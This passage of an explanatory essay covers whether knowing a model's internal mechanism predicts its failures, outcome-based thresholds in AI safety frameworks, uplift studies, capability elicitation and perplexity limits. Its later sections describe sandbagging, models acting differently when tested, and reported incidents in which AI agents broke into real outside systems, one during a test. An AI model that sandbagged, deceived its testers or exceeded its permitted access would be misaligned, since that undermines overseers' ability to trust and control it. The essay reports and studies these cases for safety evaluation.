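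The new strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order, such as ")(", so the counting rule and the nesting rule gave different answers. Most networks followed one of these two rules. A small group accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis, even though they did not use this rule on familiar strings.

Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the nesting rule in the networks' attention heads, the parts that select which earlier symbols to use. On familiar strings, some heads tracked the places where closing parentheses had outnumbered opening ones. Networks with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. This was true of both two-layer and three-layer networks, and the attention patterns improved predictions over those based on training settings alone. The result was similar for 79 networks that turned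 English statements into questions.

This is good evidence that something inside a network can predict how it will treat new cases, but weaker evidence that knowing the process can. When Li and colleagues made all heads spread their attention evenly, networks with one type of tracking head became worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, as expected, but networks with the other type became better at it. Heads of the second type had been a sign of the rule even though they interfered with applying it.

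A behavioural test could also have sorted these networks with little effort. A tester who had thought of the three rules could ask about ")(" and "())(". A network that follows the nesting rule should reject both, one that counts should accept both, and one that goes by the first symbol should accept only the second. Real networks follow such rules less consistently, so a few more strings would help. Internal evidence helps more here only if the tester cannot think of such strings. But Li and colleagues also had to think of the nesting rule before they could recognize heads that tracked it.

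### Predicting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the idea on a real language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They asked which of its answers would be wrong after a change that should not matter. The five tasks were:

- Names: read that two people were together and that one of them gave something away, and name the other person.
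- Prices: say whether a price lies between two others.
- Cities: name the country a city is in.
- Multiple choice: answer questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects.
- Harry Potter: follow an instruction to pretend not to know the books.

Both of their methods start by finding the part of the network's internal state that holds a key intermediate result. In the names task, this is whether the right name came first or second. To find it, the researchers copy part of the state from the model's run on one question into its run on another, and look for the part that changes the answer as the proposed mechanism predicts.

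The first method, counterfactual simulation, copies this part from a new question into several questions the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose the right name in the new question came second. If the model then gives the second name in each of the old questions, it had probably worked out the position correctly in the new question, and the method predicts that its answer there is right. The second method, value probing, trains a simple classifier to read "first" or "second" directly from the same part. The more confident the classifier is, the more likely the model's answer is to be right.

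Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two others. One used the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gave to its own words. The other was an ordinary probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's state at the end of the prompt. The table shows how well each method ranks right answers above wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The confidence result is the best of four versions.

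| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities: prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
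| Harry Potter: longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes in the study, including six of the seven shown here. On familiar questions, however, the ordinary probe beat it in three of the five tasks. The probe scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but 0.627 when the currency sign changed.

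Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also grew with the size of the shift. In one version of the cities task, the prompt gave two example cities from the same country before asking about a city elsewhere. When the examples came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its mistakes about equally well (0.933 and 0.932). When they came from Suriname, its accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored 0.739 while counterfactual simulation scored 0.931.

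These results are the strongest support so far for using causal knowledge of a language model's process to predict its behaviour, but they have several limits. Researchers must already have a theory of how the model does the task. For MMLU, Huang and colleagues had a theory only of how models pick an option, not of how they solve problems in law or algebra, and the lead on that benchmark was small. The search method assumes that the model stores the intermediate result in a fairly simple, linear way. Counterfactual simulation also requires running the model again for each old question. The study tests predictions of which of one model's answers are wrong, which is not quite the same as predicting which of several tied models will fail.

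### Later tests

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) applied both methods to programming. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether those programs were correct. The researchers tried to predict when these judgments were right in one programming language, using predictors fitted on another.

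For Qwen3-Coder, the two causal methods scored 0.73 on new languages, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe and 0.64 for confidence. Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by an average of 0.042 (margin of error 0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. When Campos and colleagues instead fitted the predictors for Qwen3-Coder on a benchmark of competition problems and applied them to one of practical tasks, both causal methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. The causal methods also had no advantage at predicting whether the programs themselves were correct.

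Much of the success in that last task came from recognizing hard problems. A probe applied to Qwen3-Coder's state before the model had written any code ranked programs in familiar languages as well as one applied after the program was finished (0.891 and 0.886). Someone might have got much of the same information by rating the problems' difficulty, without looking inside the model.

Ordinary probes have a mixed record too. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested whether models matched each entity in a prompt with the right obligation. Across six models and three kinds of shift, a probe fitted once beat the models' own confidence by an average of 0.100. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes did much worse on new kinds of tasks, especially with long answers. New probes fitted to the new data could still find the information in the models, but its relation to correctness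 had changed.

There is little evidence from frontier models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini performed poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Those probes monitor how people use the model, so this result is only indirect evidence about predicting the model's mistakes.

### A comparison with equal effort

An internal method can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak behavioural method. Counterfactual simulation uses many extra runs of the model. A tester could instead use those runs to ask the same question in different words and check whether the answers agree, but Huang and colleagues did not make this comparison. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes a related measure, neighbourhood invariance, which is how stable a model is under small changes to its inputs. It requires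 only a suitable choice of changes, and it has worked under shifts where other methods failed.

The value of internal signals also depends on the questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared them with a model's own estimates of how likely its answers were to be true. On questions about common misconceptions, the internal method scored 0.93 and the model's estimates scored 0.48, because the model rated the misconceptions as likely to be true. On three ordinary sets of questions, the two methods scored about the same.

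Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled the effort more carefully in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on up to four of ten facts. Another AI system saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Sometimes it also received the model's own explanation or the output of a tool that examined the network. Some models were trained to explain their rules truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some were not trained to explain them at all. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

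| Information used | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and the best internal tool | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Search for simple rules that fit the ten decisions | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

The best internal tool, which estimates how much each fact affected the decision, helped by about four to six points. Most other internal tools added little or nothing. When explanations were true, asking the model worked slightly better than any tool. The method in the last row uses only behaviour but assumes, correctly, that the hidden rule is a decision tree. It came within about three points of the best tool in every column and almost equalled it for models with false explanations.

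The tool's advantage was about ten points when the predictor saw only three decisions, and it shrank as the predictor saw more. This suggests that internal evidence is most useful when behavioural tests are scarce or expensive. However, the new cases in this study were of the same kind as the old ones, so the study does not show whether the advantage would hold under distribution shift.

### How partial knowledge misleads

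A researcher who understands part of a mechanism may predict worse than one who relies on behaviour alone. For example, spreading out the parentheses networks' attention lowered their accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher might have concluded that the attention patterns were unimportant, but the same change had large effects on new strings. The networks that fell back on the first symbol had not used that rule on familiar strings, so even a correct account of how they handled those strings would have left it out.

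Part of a model's internal state can control its answer without predicting whether the answer is right. Campos and colleagues found such a part in some layers of gpt-oss. Swapping it between programs changed the model's verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but it was no better than a random part at predicting whether the verdict was right.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) raises the possibility that a mechanism exists only for the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it. More powerful search methods increase this risk because they can fit accidental patterns in those inputs.

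Correctly identifying what a model represents is not always enough to predict whether it will succeed. Yetman gives the example of a person with an accurate map of Toronto. The map helps them navigate if they line it up with the compass, but they will reliably get lost if they line it up the wrong way round. Someone who knew only that the map was accurate would wrongly predict that the person would find their way in the second case.

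### What experiment would decide it

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest current test, which is a competition. Entrants must predict whether an AI model that is strong at mathematics and has solved an olympiad problem will still succeed when the problem's numbers or wording change. Mathematicians have written a general version of each problem, so the organisers can make these changes and check the result. Entrants may use the model's internal states, its output probabilities or other behavioural statistics, within a fixed computing budget.

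In early trials on one eight-billion-parameter model, a probe of its internal states was right 58% of the time and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both figures have wide margins of error, but they don't support the idea that internal states are the better guide. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026.

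The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* page invites entrants to find out which AI "truly understands the problem". The competition measures only whether right answers stay right after certain changes. A model could pass using a process that few people would call understanding.

A decisive experiment would need a group of models with nearly equal scores on a familiar test. Two teams would receive the same computing budget, number of hours and labelled examples. One team could only question the models, while the other could also examine their networks. Both would submit their predictions before an outside group chose the new kinds of cases, because a team that knew the shift could simply test for it. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) follows a similar order on a smaller scale. It first looks for the mechanism behind singular and plural, then tests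 whether that mechanism predicts how the model treats invented nouns, such as "wug", that are added later.

If the team with internal access was clearly better at predicting failures, that would support the rival hypothesis. If the teams did equally well, process knowledge would add little to good behavioural testing, at least with today's tools. The result might well differ between small networks and frontier models, so the experiment should include both.

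Such a test would also need many cases. The competition plans about 240, each pairing a model with a problem. If one method were right 80% of the time and another 75%, the gap on 240 cases would be only about 1.3 standard errors, assuming independent errors. Detecting a true gap of that size four times out of five would take roughly 1,100 cases, or more if many of them shared the same problems.

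## Why claims about dangerous capabilities are usually about results

AI companies have to decide whether a new model is safe to release long before researchers can explain how it works. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a safety framework that lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each capability requires. Nearly all the thresholds in these frameworks are defined by results, meaning what a model could do or help a person do.

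### Four versions of one threshold

All three frameworks cover the risk that a model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold at the ability "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help they would not otherwise have had. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "uplift", the improvement in what people can do with the model.

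Companies can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code leaves companies to set their own thresholds, which must be measurable and based on capabilities. The last row of the table gives the code's description of the risk.

| Framework | Who gets the help | What the model does | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training | Helps significantly with weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
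| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Helps meaningfully with known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Helps enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| EU code | Malicious actors | Significantly lowers the barriers or raises the possible impact | Not stated |

None of the four requires the model to understand or reason about anything. They differ in other important ways, such as the baseline. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of completing a project with the tools of 2021, 3% with AI models already on the market and 4% with a new model. The new model doubles the group's chance compared with the 2021 tools, but raises it by only a third compared with existing models.

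Google's threshold is closest to what people care about because it refers to harm itself. It is also the hardest to test, since harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on the model. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are easier to test, but they require a further argument that the help a model gives would lead to harm.

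The thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research also refer to results in the world. One of Anthropic's criteria is that the pace of AI progress doubles. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace, because two years of progress would fit into one. One of Google's thresholds applies only once a model "has been used to accelerate AI development", so the warning comes late. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by pairing a similar "lagging indicator" with a leading one, a research agent that outperforms people.

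One of Google's thresholds does mention a process, the "instrumental reasoning abilities" that might let a model undermine human control. But Google explains the danger in terms of two results: finding and using facts about the model's own situation, and getting around basic oversight. A model that achieved both without anything people would call reasoning would be just as worrying.

### Why the frameworks leave out the process

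The argument for defining capabilities by results is especially strong for dangerous capabilities. If a model gives an attacker correct instructions, the harm to victims is the same whether the model recalled the instructions or worked them out.

The process a model uses can affect how far the danger extends, since recall might be enough for known weapons but would rarely be enough for new ones. Anthropic addresses this with a separate threshold for new weapons. It covers models that can "functionally substitute for" scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team would not need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The word "functionally" suggests that the model need not know things the way a specialist does.

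Regulators also need criteria they can check. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. A law that applied only to models that "truly understand" chemistry would be hard to enforce, because experts disagree about what understanding is and outsiders can rarely examine a company's networks.

But requiring dangers to be measurable can leave some of them out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI does leave dangers it cannot yet measure well off its main list, but it keeps a second list of capabilities that need more research. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous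 AI development. Companies may test for these capabilities privately, but a regulator who relied on these public benchmarks would learn nothing about them.

Even an observable result can be hard to judge. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

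Another reason to leave out the process is that waiting for proof of it could delay action. When OpenAI tested Astra, then an unreleased model, it acted before it had proof even of the result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that Astra might have reached "Critical", the company's highest cybersecurity threshold, and that OpenAI could not rule this out. The company immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold, based on its ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

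Acting on a suspicion makes sense when missing a danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm. Suppose safeguards would prevent a harm 50 times as bad as the burden of adding them. They are worth adding if the chance that the model would otherwise cause the harm is above 1 in 50, or 2%. Proof would require a much higher probability.

### Comparing people with and without a model

Researchers can test the kind of claim used in these thresholds with an uplift study. They give one group of people access to a model, withhold it from another, and compare how well the two groups do on the same tasks. If they assign people at random, any other differences between the groups should be due to chance, so a large difference in results is good evidence that access to the model caused it.

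An uplift study measures a model's effect on particular people, not an ability of the model alone. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* therefore does not classify studies as capability evaluations if they treat AI help as an intervention on people. A model could be able to answer many questions about laboratory work and still give no uplift, perhaps because novices don't know what to ask it. It could also help novices a lot without helping experts.

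In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial therefore found no significant uplift on its main measure, but that doesn't rule out an uplift. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. A trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

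The results for individual tasks were slightly more favourable to the models. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, and the largest gap was 69% to 55%, or about 1.7 standard errors. Combining the tasks, Active Site estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial help.

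The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, or about people with more training or time. Researchers could apply the result to those cases more easily if they knew why the models helped or failed to help. For example, if the main obstacle was manual skill, a model with more knowledge might make little difference.

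### Showing that a model cannot do something

A model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than a success, but safety decisions often depend on failures. Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk because it should lack the necessary capabilities. Burden warns that flawed evaluations can make people too confident that a system lacks a dangerous characteristic.

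A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore needs evidence that testers tried hard enough to elicit it. OpenAI tests models at their most capable settings, with the best supporting software available, and in versions that almost never refuse for safety reasons. It also considers training the model further if it plans to release the weights, since attackers could then do the same. Even so, it treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people might get from the model.

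Companies don't always meet this standard. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

The number of attempts can matter a lot. Suppose a model fails a task 60 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%. But at a success rate of 5%, a user who tried 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The 60 failures are therefore weak evidence that a persistent user would fail, at least if the user can recognize a success.

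Google points out that attackers may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than a company puts into testing for it. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to work much harder than it does. Its own progress in speeding up research is therefore useful evidence about how close its models are to the AI research threshold.

More attempts don't help if the model is holding back. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for responding to an evaluation in a way that differs significantly from performance under real conditions. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability whenever it would succeed if it tried. Under that definition, a tester who claims that a model lacks a capability has to show that the model tried.

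Evidence about process becomes important again when a model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The model's written reasoning or internal activity might contain signs that it recognized the test or knew an answer it didn't give. Its behaviour can also provide evidence. For instance, a model that solves hard problems but fails easier ones of the same type may be failing on purpose. When testers can't rule out sandbagging, OpenAI's framework allows them to use instead a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

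### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Claims of inability become less useful as models improve. Anthropic expects that the argument that an AI system won't commit sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Once a model can carry out serious sabotage, the argument has to rest on other things, such as restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities.

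The frameworks use both kinds of evidence, but usually at different stages. Under Google's framework, the company must examine the risk that a model will act against human control once the model reaches a capability threshold. The company may then accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would lead to harm.

Rare behaviour is hard to rule out by counting results. To be 95% confident that a model does something less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs in which it never happens. Even at a rate of once in 10,000, it would happen about 100 times in a million runs. Clean test runs also show little if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Predicting its behaviour outside tests requires some idea of why it acts as it does.

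Two investigations in 2026 illustrate the difference. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

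The break-ins show that the models could enter such systems, but not what the models would do next time. If a model entered a real system only because it could not have known the system was real, accurate information should prevent a repeat. If it ignored good evidence that the system was real because it was intent on finishing its task, it could do the same in tasks unrelated to security. A model that knowingly deceived its testers would be more worrying still, because it might also hide the behaviour in later tests.

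Investigators can study these possibilities without deciding whether a model has motives in the human sense. They could repeat a test with clearer evidence that a system is real, or remove the reward for a high score, and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also read the model's written reasoning, though it may be incomplete.

OpenAI changed its approach after the Hugging Face incident and the early results for Astra. It announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger evidence throughout training of aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows people's intentions and accepts their oversight. It had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

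OpenAI's new monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it monitors. It plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to include these safeguards.

### Perplexity as a limit on progress

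On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's concern that even a perfectly aligned system "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

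Such limits require a common scale. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n tokens that actually come next in a text, then:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training, and does so before the later training stages that turn a text predictor into a finished product. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Those losses correspond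 to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

Perplexity also measures results, but hardly anyone worries about how well a model predicts private code. It is useful as a limit only if it tracks results people care about, such as help with weapons or the automation of research. The link with mathematics is suggestive, but it doesn't show that lower loss caused the gains, because OpenAI improved other parts of its training over the same years.

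Pachocki argues that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and that companies can game them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies can game perplexity too, and that perplexity does not correlate well with the full range of a model's capabilities. His clearest evidence, as The Rupture Brief reports it, is a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The two models have the same loss, about 0.904, but because of later training they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

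One pair of models doesn't show that perplexity is a poor guide in general. It might still separate weak models from strong ones, much as accuracy on familiar data does. But a limit on loss would make perplexity less informative. If every company trained its models to the same permitted loss, any remaining differences in capability would come from things that loss doesn't measure. Kaplan expects companies to respond by expanding reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards outputs with high scores, and warns that this may be more dangerous.

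Kaplan also objects that each company measures loss on its own code, so the figures aren't comparable. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 on routine code and 1.6 on everything else. The same model would average 0.90 on a collection that is half routine code and 1.25 on one that is a quarter routine. A shared set of hidden text, held by an outside evaluator, could solve this problem, but perplexity would still not measure the effects of later training.

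Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once. Researchers could test whether perplexity should be one of them by checking how well it predicts the results named in the safety frameworks, using finished models from several companies. Even if it predicted those results well, it would indicate only what the models can do, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they tend to do. Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this, since companies could not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour met a specified standard.
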